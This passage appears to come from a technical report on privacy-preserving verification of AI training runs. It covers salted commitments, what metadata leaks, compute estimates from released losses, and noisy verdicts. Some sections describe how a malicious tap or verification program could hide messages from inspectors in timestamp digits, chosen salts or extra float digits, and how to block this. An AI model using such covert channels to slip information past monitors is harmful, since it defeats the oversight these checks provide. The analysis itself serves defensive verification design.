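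Suppose the developer publishes the hash of a short description of the example model's architecture, and the inspector considers 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) descriptions plausible. The inspector can hash each one until a result matches the published hash. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, analyse a similar attack using the speed of a Bitcoin-mining chip, 200 trillion hashes per second. At that speed, trying every description takes 5.5 milliseconds. They expect longer inputs to slow such chips by a factor of 10 to 100, but the search would still take less than a second.

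The developer can prevent the attack by adding a salt, a long random number, before hashing:

commitment = H(salt ‖ description),

where ‖ means joining the two together. If the salt has 256 bits, testing a single description against every possible salt would take about 10⁵⁵ years at the same speed. The commitment is still binding, and the developer can later give the salt to a protected computer or use it as a private input to a zero-knowledge proof.

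Each commitment needs a fresh salt. If two runs use the same architecture and the same salt, their hashes match, and the inspector learns that the developer reused the design. In a Merkle tree, every piece of data needs its own salt, because the proof that one piece belongs to the tree includes the hash of its neighbour. If that neighbour is an unsalted copy of a public web page, the inspector may be able to identify it.

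### Missing salts in published designs

The blueprint from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues commits to

H(H(specification) ‖ R(dataset) ‖ R(starting weights)),

where R is the root of a Merkle tree. The formula has no salt. If the developer published only the outer hash, an attacker would normally have to guess all three parts at once, which is hopeless for a secret dataset. But the paper's overview diagram shows the three parts as separate public hashes, and an attacker could then test guesses about the specification alone.

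The specification contains the random seeds for training, which would work as a salt if they were long and unpredictable, but engineers often pick a number like 42. Even a random 32-bit seed would increase the number of candidates only from 2⁴⁰ to 2⁷², and a thousand of the chips could try them all in under seven hours. Other unknown entries in the file would lengthen the search, but adding a proper salt is easier than working out whether they lengthen it enough.

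Jin and colleagues also use plain hashes of arrays such as each layer's weights. This is harmless for secret trained weights because nobody can guess them. But their formula also covers the optimiser's records at the start of training, which are normally all zeros with the common AdamW optimiser. A client could hash zero-filled arrays of every plausible length until one matched, and so learn how many weights each layer has.

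Liu and Sharma mix secret material into most of their hashes, which has the same effect as a salt. They leave it out of one set of fingerprints so that others can check whether a known passage was in the training data. For each window of L tokens, starting at position r, the system records

h(r) = t(r)·aᴸ⁻¹ + t(r+1)·aᴸ⁻² + … + t(r+L−1) mod p,

where t(r) is the number of the token at position r, and a and p are constants that anyone checking a passage has to know. If the certificate lists these fingerprints in order, as the paper's record format implies, they reveal much more than the presence of known passages. Multiplying one fingerprint by a and subtracting the result from the next cancels all but two tokens:

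h(r+1) − a·h(r) = t(r+L) − aᴸ·t(r) mod p.

An observer can try each of, say, 128,000 possible tokens for t(r) and keep the one that makes t(r+L) a valid token. If p has about 61 bits, a wrong guess will almost never make t(r+L) valid, so the observer could read the training text from the certificate. That would defeat the privacy Liu and Sharma promise for undeclared data. Keeping the fingerprints inside a protected computer would prevent this, but the public could no longer check passages independently.

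### What the surrounding records reveal

Salts protect the contents of a record, but not its size, its date or the fact that it exists.

| Record | What an observer can infer | In the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the first and last checkpoints | length of the run | about 67 days at the chip speed assumed earlier |
| Gaps between checkpoints | restarts, and so the number of chips | about eight restarts a day |
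| Depth of the dataset's Merkle tree | size of the dataset, within a factor of two | 31 levels, or 8.8 to 17.6 trillion tokens |
| Size of a stored copy of the weights | number of weights | 810 gigabytes, or 405 billion weights |
| Highest valid layer and server numbers | number of layers and size of the cluster | 126 layers and 2,048 eight-chip servers |
| Attestation logs | types and number of machines, software versions | H100 chips and their software |
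| Number of traffic hashes | amount of data moved | 5.4 million hashes per copy of the weights |
| Dates of requests for a check | release plans | a model that is nearly ready |

An observer can estimate a cluster's size from its number of restarts, because large clusters fail at a fairly steady rate. Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, based on Meta's figures for the example model. An observer who counted eight restarts a day on a similar cluster would estimate that it had 8 × 50,000 / 24, or about 17,000 chips. If the run lasted 67 days, the observer could estimate its total compute at about 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure the developer had kept out of its proofs. Failure rates could easily differ by a factor of two between clusters, though, and the estimate would be wrong by the same factor.

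A proof that a piece belongs to the tree reveals the tree's depth because it contains one hash per level. A tree with 31 levels holds between 2³⁰ and 2³¹ pieces, each assumed in the table to contain 8,192 tokens. In the blueprint, the inspector also picks random positions in the dataset for the first proof, and so must know the exact number of pieces.

The number of layers leaks in a similar way. The blueprint's inspector chooses a step and a layer to test, while a client of Jin and colleagues' system chooses a range of steps and a range of layers. Even if nobody tells the inspector how many layers there are, an error message for layer 127 would reveal it.

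The traffic figure assumes that a network tap computes one hash for every 100 packets of 1,500 bytes. Each copy of the weights that crosses the tap then produces a burst of hashes, and the inspector can estimate the model's size by counting the hashes. Liu and Sharma's certificate leaks size in a similar way, since its length grows with the number of weights.

Attestation logs can also help an attacker, because an exact firmware version shows which known flaws a machine still has. Liu and Sharma's first record contains a timestamp, information about the software build and the system's configuration.

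### Evidence from certificate logs

Public logs of website certificates show that outsiders do read metadata. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the right website, and the logs let anyone spot fraudulent certificates. The logs also list host names, so a company may reveal an unannounced service's name by obtaining a certificate for it.

*The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018) describes a test of whether anyone was watching the certificate logs. The researchers created 11 web addresses, each with 12 random characters to make it unguessable, and revealed them only by obtaining certificates that appeared in the logs. They ran the name server for these addresses so they could see every lookup, and they excluded lookups made by the certificate issuer. Within minutes, outsiders began using the logged names to find targets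 for scanning. An intelligence service with access to a rival's training logs would presumably watch them at least as closely.

### What the remedies cost the inspector

Salts prevent the inspector from comparing hashes directly to check whether two supposedly separate runs share a checkpoint, or whether a dataset contains a known forbidden file. A verification program has to make these comparisons instead. A developer might claim to have lost a salt, so the agreement should treat a missing salt as a failed check.

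Padding a Merkle tree with dummy pieces hides the size of the dataset. Padding the example tree to 2³⁴ pieces would cover datasets of up to 141 trillion tokens, but only one piece in nine would be real, so the inspector would need about 27,000 random samples instead of 3,000 for the same chance of finding a violation. Letting the verification program choose the positions from the joint random seed and keep them private would take less work, and would also hide the number of layers and servers. However, the inspector could then no longer target a piece or layer that looked suspicious.

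To hide restarts, the developer can publish a commitment every hour, committing to the last checkpoint again with a new salt if the run is down. But this also conceals downtime that could point to hidden work. In one day, 16,384 chips can perform about 5.7 × 10²³ operations, roughly enough to train a model with 30 billion weights on three trillion tokens. The verification program should therefore add up the unexplained downtime from private logs and reveal only whether the total exceeds an agreed limit.

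Inspections can follow a fixed schedule too. If the developer submits something every month, using a dummy job when no model is ready, the dates reveal nothing about its release plans. A violation could then go unnoticed for up to a month, and the developer might have to wait just as long for approval of a finished model.

A program can check attestation logs privately to confirm that every machine runs approved software, and release only that result. If someone later discovers a flaw in one approved version, the inspector won't know which past checks it affects.

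A third party could hold the detailed logs and send the inspector one salted hash of them each day. Nobody could then rewrite the logs unnoticed, and the inspector would see the details only during an investigation. But the inspector would find it harder to notice odd patterns early, such as restarts that happen only at weekends.

Cankaya suggests coarse labels for the network taps' hashes. The developer keeps a private manifest with details of each piece of traffic, and can give the inspector a public version with only coarse labels, for example that a certain range of hashes belongs to a file download. The protected computers later check whether the labels are true. Labels help the inspector choose what to examine. If hidden work is likely only in a kind of traffic that makes up 1% of the total, an inspector without labels needs about 100 times as many random samples to examine that traffic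 equally well. But labels also leak information. With four possible labels, a list of 1,000 objects can carry up to 2,000 bits.

### Why the taps send no timestamps

Cankaya's taps send the inspector hashes without the time of capture, because a malicious tap could hide a message in a timestamp's last digits. If the tap reported times in nanoseconds but the developer could check them only to the nearest microsecond, the last three digits could carry almost 10 bits, and five timestamps would be enough to send the example model's architecture. The developer can check every digit of a plain hash by recomputing it from its own copy of the traffic. Because the hashes arrive without timestamps, both sides record when they receive each one. The developer's equipment also controls when the hashes go out, as it does for verdicts leaving the evaluation room.

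A tap must not choose its own salts, because it could try different ones until the hash began with the bits it wanted to send. Sending 20 bits this way would take about a million attempts. The developer could supply the salts, but Cankaya and colleagues instead recommend hashing more data at once. If a model's answers leave the data centre one token per packet and the tap hashes each packet separately, an inspector could read the answers with a table of about 200,000 hashes. Unpredictable details in each packet, such as the time of the response, make this harder, but future formats may omit them. If each token had 1,000 plausible values, one specialised chip could guess sequences of almost seven tokens within a month. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest sending at least 10 tokens at a time or hashing 100 packets together.

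This protects unusual text, but the inspector could still recognise a stock reply or a public file of any length if its boundaries matched those of the hashed group. Larger groups also require more computation per check. In Cankaya and colleagues' extreme example, a single hash covers a month of traffic, so checking it would require repeating a month of computation.

Leaving out timestamps makes the inspector's records less precise. If the developer's equipment releases hashes once an hour, the inspector can't tell whether a declared job took 10 minutes or 50. The developer could exaggerate how long its declared jobs take and use the spare time to run hidden jobs. More frequent releases would make this harder, but would also reveal more about when the cluster was busy.

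## Releasing loss and benchmark results

Some agreements would require the developer to release a certified number, such as a model's loss or its benchmark score, instead of a verdict. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI companies should compare their models by loss and use it to set shared safety standards. Each company could then promise not to train a model below a certain loss until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Even a zero-knowledge proof of the loss would reveal it, because the loss is part of the public statement being proved.

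### From a loss to an amount of compute

To measure loss, a program runs the model on a test text and records the probability the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that gave every correct token a probability of 15% would have a loss of −ln 0.15, or about 1.90. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, would be about 6.7, meaning its predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 6.7 equally likely tokens.

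Loss falls in a fairly regular way as models and datasets grow, and a scaling law describes this with a formula. The best-known one is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for having too few weights, and the third is the penalty for too little data. Together they make up the reducible loss.

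Hoffmann and colleagues published this formula in 2022, after training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights. They concluded that a developer who doubles the number of weights should also double the number of tokens. But Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that the published coefficients didn't fit the data. They recovered 240 of the data points from a chart by reading the position and colour of each dot, then fitted the formula again. The original team's fitting software had stopped too early. The 2022 paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens.

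| | Original fit, unrounded | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Best number of tokens per weight | about 70 | about 20 |

For the example run, the corrected fit gives

482.01 / (405 × 10⁹)^0.3478 = 0.0443

2,085.43 / (15.6 × 10¹²)^0.3658 = 0.0311

The reducible loss is therefore 0.0754, and the predicted loss is 1.8172 + 0.0754 = 1.8926. Suppose the developer releases exactly this number. Many combinations of weights and tokens would produce it, so an outsider has to assume that the developer divided its compute between the two in the best way. The reducible loss R then depends only on the compute C:

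R ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.178), and so C ∝ R^(−5.61).

Solving the formula under this assumption gives 598 billion weights, 9.9 trillion tokens and 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The compute estimate is 6% too low, and the size estimate is 48% too high. Meta used about 39 tokens per weight, while the optimum under the corrected fit is about 17 at this scale. Loss changes little near the best split of compute between weights and tokens, so an outsider can estimate the compute closely even when the size estimate is far off.

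Rounding the loss to two decimals adds an error of up to 0.005. That is small compared with 1.89, but it is almost 7% of the reducible loss, and the power of 5.61 magnifies it:

(0.0804 / 0.0754)^5.61 = 1.43

(0.0754 / 0.0704)^5.61 = 1.47

An outsider can therefore use a rounded loss to estimate the compute to within a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If the certificate gives a loss of 1.89, the true loss is between 1.885 and 1.895, which corresponds to 3.0 to 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That range contains 35 of the 270 compute figures considered earlier, so the outsider has learned about 3 of the secret's 8.1 bits.

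### Why the estimate can be badly wrong

This calculation treats the coefficients as exact, but the corrected E has a standard error of 0.03, six times the largest rounding error. With the other coefficients fixed, raising E by 0.03 would multiply the compute estimate by 17, and lowering it by 0.03 would divide the estimate by 6.5. This range overstates the uncertainty because errors in the coefficients tend to offset each other. With the original coefficients, the same loss of 1.8926 gives an estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, one-thirtieth of the true figure.

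Later research has supported Hoffmann's advice on dividing compute between weights and data more strongly than it has supported the coefficients. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original method and results against various disturbances and confirmed the advice. It also recounts how researchers traced much of the disagreement with a 2020 scaling law to that law's omission of some weights from its count. These findings do not make E precise enough for an outsider to trust the third decimal of a loss.

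The shape of the formula is also uncertain. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative that fits several collections of training runs better. The alternative cut the error by a factor of six in one test of predictions far beyond the fitted runs, but by only 6% in another. The example model has about 25 times as many weights as the largest models used to fit the original law, so any estimate of its compute depends on this kind of extrapolation.

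Even a perfect formula applies to only one tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose the developer's tokens are 10% longer on average. Each token then contains more text to predict, so an equally good model has a loss about 10% higher, or 2.08. The formula would then give 3.1 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the true number. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this problem, but an outsider needs to know which method the developer used.

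The test text matters just as much. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents the loss figures that Anthropic released in response to OpenAI. They fall from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.225 for an unreleased model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. These figures are far below 1.8172, the lowest loss the formula allows, so the formula can't produce a compute estimate from them. OpenAI's figures are also below that limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so the figures can't be used to rank the two companies.

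An inspector who chooses the test text can get around some of this by training small models on public data, measuring their loss on the same text and fitting a new curve. The inspector may also be able to learn about the training data, because models predict text they have seen in training better than similar text they haven't. An unusually low loss on one book, for example, suggests that the developer trained on it. The two sides should therefore agree on one large, varied test text before training begins.

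Better data and algorithms lower the loss without any extra operations. An outsider using an old scaling law therefore learns the *effective compute*, the amount the old methods would have needed to reach the same loss. At the rate of improvement in the RAND report on algorithmic insights, the compute needed for a given performance would have halved six times between 2022 and 2026. A developer could then reach a loss of 1.8926 with 5.6 × 10²³ operations, and the outsider's estimate would be 64 times too high.

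Something like this seems to have happened with Anthropic's Claude models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind them (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations, and that some used far less, including models that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributes many of the recent gains to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, but a reply from Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing this hurts Anthropic competitively, even though the statement, like a threshold verdict, gives no exact figures.

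### What OpenAI's loss record revealed

Pachocki's proposal came with a record of OpenAI's progress, which he admits gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. The record contains the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR's plausible range for the speed-up is 4 to 10 times.

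Outsiders learned a good deal about OpenAI's strategy from this. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in that period must have come mostly from later stages of training. Rivals also learned from the record that the company had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for its best public model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

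They could not work out how much compute OpenAI had used. Raschka would still like to see the same chart with training operations on the horizontal axis. Without them, an outsider would have to guess E for OpenAI's code. It must be below 0.732, since a model has already reached that loss, but this leaves a wide range. Loss fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The table shows how much effective compute would have to grow to explain this, if the power of 5.61 from the corrected fit also applied to OpenAI's models:

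| Assumed E | Reducible loss, GPT-4o | Reducible loss, GPT-6.2 Astra | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.904 | 0.761 | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 0.404 | 0.261 | 12 times |
| 0.7 | 0.204 | 0.061 | 870 times |

Even with the correct row, a reader could not tell extra operations from better algorithms. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that the faster fall has an ordinary explanation. By this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used compute that had become available in the meantime. The published losses fit this account, but they would also fit a sudden burst of new algorithms.

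There are also doubts about the measurements. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the record may not correct for this. The amount of test code was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Ord has also objected that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* partly answers this last objection. It found that losses on code, web pages and other text were strongly correlated across 19 models with public weights, and that the choice of text hardly affected the main result.

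OpenAI reported its losses to three decimal places. If observers considered any value from 0.700 to 1.000 possible, each loss could carry 8.2 bits, and all 13 together could carry 107 bits. OpenAI chose to publish them, but a developer with a 100-bit leakage budget would have exceeded it by doing the same.

### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

An outsider can also try to estimate compute from benchmark scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) takes this approach, fitting scaling laws to existing public models instead of training new ones. Within a family of similar models, a combined measure of ability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, so an outsider needs to know the compute of at least one model in the family, which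 a secretive developer may not have disclosed.

Combining many benchmarks reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it. The research group Epoch AI combines them in its Capabilities Index, which gives GPT-5.2 Pro a score of 155.07, with an uncertainty range of 153.04 to 157.24. If, for example, a model family gained 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, an error of 2.1 points (half the width of that range) would change the compute estimate by a factor of 10^0.21, or about 1.6. Rounding a loss to two decimals has about the same effect.

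The much larger error comes from training after the pretraining stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. Their losses were almost the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's version of the index and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Using the same round figure, that 22-point gap would correspond to 160 times as much compute. Reinforcement learning does use compute, but the score doesn't show how much. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored only 137, so loss and index score can even rank models in opposite orders.

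Ivanov measured how large this effect is across the 19 public models, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A formula using only a model's loss and release date explained 90% of the variation in their Epoch scores. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best public-weight models improved overall. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to closed models.

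If it does, a developer should be wary of releasing both the loss and the benchmark score of the same model. A rival could then compare the score with those of other models with the same loss and date. If the score were well above theirs, the rival would learn that the developer has unusually good methods for the later stages of training, which may be worth trying to steal.

### Exact values, rounded values and verdicts

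Rounding limits these inferences by an amount that is easy to calculate. On the curve for the best split of compute, runs between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations have losses between 1.86 and 1.96. The protected program can report any loss outside this range as the nearest endpoint, which, together with rounding, fixes the number of possible outputs.

| Released about the example run | Possible outputs | Capacity | Compute an outsider would infer |
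|---|---|---|---|
| Loss as a 32-bit number | about 4.3 billion | 32 bits | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Loss to three decimals (1.893) | 102 | 6.7 bits | 3.3 to 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Loss to two decimals (1.89) | 11 | 3.5 bits | 3.0 to 6.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Loss to one decimal (1.9) | 2 | 1 bit | above 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Whether the loss is below 1.90 (yes) | 2 | 1 bit | above 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The true figure, 3.8 × 10²⁵, is outside the range estimated from three decimals because the developer did not split its compute as the outsider assumed. More digits narrow the range but do not correct the error from that assumption.

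The extra digits are still dangerous because they can carry a hidden message, as the last digits of a timestamp can. The usual 32-bit format has about 84,000 numbers between 1.885 and 1.895, enough to encode 16 bits. A malicious verification program could use them to leak the number of layers and the model's main width, which together take 12.6 bits. The developer could recompute the loss to check, but unless the hardware gives exactly repeatable results, the hidden message would look like ordinary rounding error. The program should therefore round the loss before releasing it from the protected computer.

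Benchmark scores also have more digits than an inspector needs. On a test of 1,000 questions, releasing the result for each question can leak 1,000 bits. Releasing only the number of correct answers can leak 10 bits, and rounding the score to a whole percentage reduces this to 6.7 bits. A model that answers 80% of such questions correctly would typically score 1.3 percentage points higher or lower on a new set of the same kind, so an honest inspector loses almost no information about its ability when the score is rounded to a whole percentage.

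Rounding protects less if the developer releases many rounded values. If the inspector measures the model on 100 texts and knows how hard each one is, the rounding errors largely cancel out in the average, which could be accurate to about 0.0003. Releasing the loss of every checkpoint is also risky, because 100 losses at two decimals could carry up to 346 bits, and the shape of the loss curve might show when the developer changed the learning rate. Releasing only one rounded loss, for the final model, avoids both problems.

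To enforce a shared limit like the one Pachocki proposes, the inspector only needs to know whether the loss has crossed the limit. Checking the loss against several different limits would allow the binary search described earlier, which could find the loss to two decimals in four answers.

Kaplan mainly doubts that a limit on loss would work. A developer could worsen its loss on purpose, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, with little harm to the finished model. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing, whereas lowering a benchmark score means either selling a worse product or cheating on the test. The limit could also push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Kaplan would therefore track benchmark results alongside loss. If the inspector receives only a verdict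 on each, these can leak at most 2 bits in total, compared with about 10 for a loss to two decimals and a score in whole percentages.

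## Adding noise to verdicts

Rounding makes a released number less precise, while adding random noise also leaves an observer unsure whether the answer is true. Survey researchers have long used noise for embarrassing questions. Each person tosses a coin in private and, depending on the result, answers honestly or at random. Anyone can then deny that their answer was honest, but the researchers can still estimate the overall share of people for whom each answer is true.

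### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy is the standard guarantee for noisy answers. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*, give the usual definition. A randomised program M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two neighbouring secrets x and x′ and any set S of outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

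Neighbouring secrets differ in one unit, such as one person's record. At ε = 0.1, changing that unit can make an output at most 1.11 times as likely, and at ε = 1 at most 2.72 times. At ε = 0 the output doesn't depend on the secret, so it leaks nothing but is also useless. Many systems use a looser version that adds a tiny allowance, δ, to the right-hand side.

The choice of unit determines what the guarantee protects. Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, with an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma* that the model essentially can't reveal a fact that occurred in only one sequence, but it can reveal a fact that occurred in many. Google detected no memorisation of training text. Diwan, Wang and Alabi object in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that Google's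 test probably missed the sequences most likely to be memorised.

A guarantee for each sequence does little to protect the secrets in a developer's inventory. If two datasets differ in n sequences, the factor grows to e^(nε). The example run has about 1.9 billion sequences of 8,192 tokens, so shifting one percentage point of the data mixture from general text to code changes 19 million of them. At ε = 1, the permitted factor is e^19,000,000, which provides no protection.

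To hide the mixture, differential privacy has to protect the whole run as one unit. A run that obeys the rule and a run that breaks it are then neighbours, so they must have similar chances of failing. If ε is 1 and honest developers fail 1% of the time, violators can fail at most 2.7% of the time. This limit follows from the definition of differential privacy, so no program can avoid it.

### A verdict that is sometimes false

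The simplest noisy check reports the true verdict with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite verdict otherwise. At ε = 1 the verdict is true 73% of the time, so 27% of violators pass and 27% of honest developers fail.

The Shannon capacity falls from 1 bit to

1 + 0.73 log₂ 0.73 + 0.27 log₂ 0.27 ≈ 0.16 bits.

The min-capacity falls only to log₂(2 × 0.73), or 0.55 bits.

An inspector can reduce the error by asking for fresh verdicts on the same question and taking the majority, but each verdict adds to the privacy loss. The ε values for separate answers add up, which is why Lyu, Su and Li (2016) call ε a privacy budget in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*.

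| Fresh verdicts | Majority is wrong | Total ε | Min-capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 1 | 0.55 bits |
| 5 | 12.4% | 5 | 0.81 bits |
| 11 | 4.8% | 11 | 0.93 bits |
| 23 | 0.9% | 23 | 0.99 bits |

The inspector needs 23 verdicts to bring the error below 1%. By then the permitted factor is e²³, almost 10 billion, and the inspector has learned 0.99 bits, nearly the whole bit. A single verdict with ε = 4.6 would also be wrong 1% of the time and leak the same amount. Any verdict accurate enough to act on leaks about as much as one without noise.

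A more careful formula sometimes gives a lower total. For k answers, Wang, in *Lecture 4 SVT, Linear Query Release (Part II) and Private Selection*, gives

ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

With δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives a total ε of 34 for the 23 verdicts, which is worse than simple addition. The formula helps when each verdict is very noisy. At ε = 0.1 per verdict, reaching a 1% error takes about 2,160 verdicts, and the formula gives a total of 33, compared with 216 from simple addition.

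The developer can block this averaging by tossing the coin once for each question and repeating the stored answer. But this also prevents anyone from correcting the errors, and the inspector can still get a new coin toss by slightly changing the compute limit.

### The cost of a false accusation

Suppose inspectors check 100 runs under a treaty and two of them break the rule. At ε = 1, about 26 honest runs and one or two violating runs will receive a "fail" verdict, so only about one in 19 "fail" verdicts will be correct.

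Each fail should lead to an investigation, in which an honest developer has to open logs or data to show that it complied. The noise reduces leakage by 0.45 bits per verdict but creates a 27% chance of a disclosure that could reveal thousands of bits. A government that believes a false accusation may also resume its own forbidden training, and a real violator can blame its fail on the noise. If inspectors respond by ignoring isolated fails, the check will no longer deter violations.

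Asking fewer questions is better. A 100-bit leakage budget covers 100 truthful verdicts or 182 noisy ones, of which about 49 would be wrong.

### Counts and test scores

Noise works much better when an answer combines many units and the secret is about one of them. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017) describes a trusted server that adds random noise to the true answer. One record can change a count by at most 1, so the server can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero with scale 1/ε. The average error is 1/ε, and 95% of errors are below 3/ε.

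Suppose the example run has a million batches. A classifier wrongly flags 100 of them in an honest run and would flag 1,000 in a violator's run. At ε = 0.1, the noise changes the count by 10 batches on average. If the program fails any run with a noisy count above 550, it will give a wrong verdict less than once in a billion billion checks. The noise still hides whether any particular batch, perhaps one with a customer's documents, was flagged.

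Adding noise doesn't hide the total number of flagged batches. Publishing the noisy count could reveal about 14 bits about that number, so the program should release only the verdict. The method also can't detect a single forbidden batch, because noise of 10 is much larger than the difference between zero and one.

Test scores behave similarly. One question on a 1,000-question test changes the score by 0.1 percentage points, so at ε = 1 the noise adds an average error of 0.1 points, far less than the 1.3 points of ordinary variation mentioned earlier. Because the noise is scaled to the effect of one question, it protects the contents of the test but not the model's ability.

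The error grows when people use the same test repeatedly. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, note that standard statistics assumes analysts choose their methods before seeing the data, but in practice they reuse data and adjust their methods. If 100 scores share a total ε of 1 and their privacy losses simply add up, each score gets 0.01 and the average error rises to 10 points. A test with 10,000 questions would reduce it to 1 point. The Ladder mechanism can also limit the damage by reporting a new score only when it clearly beats the best so far.

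### Many questions with few "yes" answers

Suppose an inspector has a list of 1,000 forbidden sources and asks, for each one, whether more than 10,000 training documents came from it. An honest developer expects "no" every time. If the 1,000 counts each got their own noise and shared a total ε of 1, errors could reach 11,500 documents, which is more than the limit itself. (All the error figures in this example hold with 99% probability.)

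The sparse vector technique avoids this by charging only for "yes" answers. In the version that Lyu and colleagues recommend, the program

1. adds Laplace noise to the limit once and keeps the noisy limit secret;
2. adds fresh noise to each count, with a scale proportional to c, the number of "yes" answers allowed;
3. reports only whether the noisy count reaches the noisy limit;
4. stops after c "yes" answers.

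Extra "no" answers add no privacy loss because they all share the noise in the limit. Adding one document raises any count by at most 1, and raising the noisy limit by 1 would cancel that effect for every "no" at once. The privacy loss from all the "no" answers therefore depends only on that one shift in the limit's noise.

With m questions, the error α and the probability β of exceeding it satisfy β = 2mc·e^(−αε/8c), according to *Deciding Accuracy of Differential Privacy Schemes* (2020). Solving for the error gives

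α = (8c/ε) ln(2mc/β).

For 1,000 questions, one allowed "yes" and ε = 1, the error is 98 documents. Asking a million questions would raise the error only to 153 documents, but allowing five "yes" answers to the original 1,000 questions would raise it to 553. The method therefore suits rules that developers rarely break.

Adding noise doesn't help with the binary search for the run's compute, where about half the answers may be "yes" and the unit to protect is the whole run. Stopping at the first "yes" already limits the capacity to log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits, without noise, and adding noise also protects individual documents.

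Small mistakes can ruin the privacy guarantee. Lyu and colleagues examined six versions and found that only two, including their own, provided the intended privacy. Three gave no guarantee at any finite ε. Two of those kept answering no matter how many times they had said "yes", and one of them also added no noise to the counts. The third released the noisy count along with each "yes", which revealed information about the secret limit.

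### Noise set by simulation

Working out how much one unit can change an answer is hard for a complicated program. Xiao and Devadas (2022), in *PAC Privacy*, proposed setting the noise by experiment. The developer chooses a probability distribution over plausible secrets, runs the program on many samples from it, and measures how much the outputs vary. If a single output has variance s² and the developer adds Gaussian noise with variance σ², the mutual information is at most

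½ ln(1 + s²/σ²) nats,

where a nat is 1.44 bits. To stay within a limit of B nats, *SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026), which applies the method to databases, sets σ² = s²/(2B). It recalculates the noise as the system answers more queries.

The method doesn't require analysing the program's code, which is an advantage when the program contains a classifier. However, it needs many runs, so it would be impractical for a check that replays long stretches of training.

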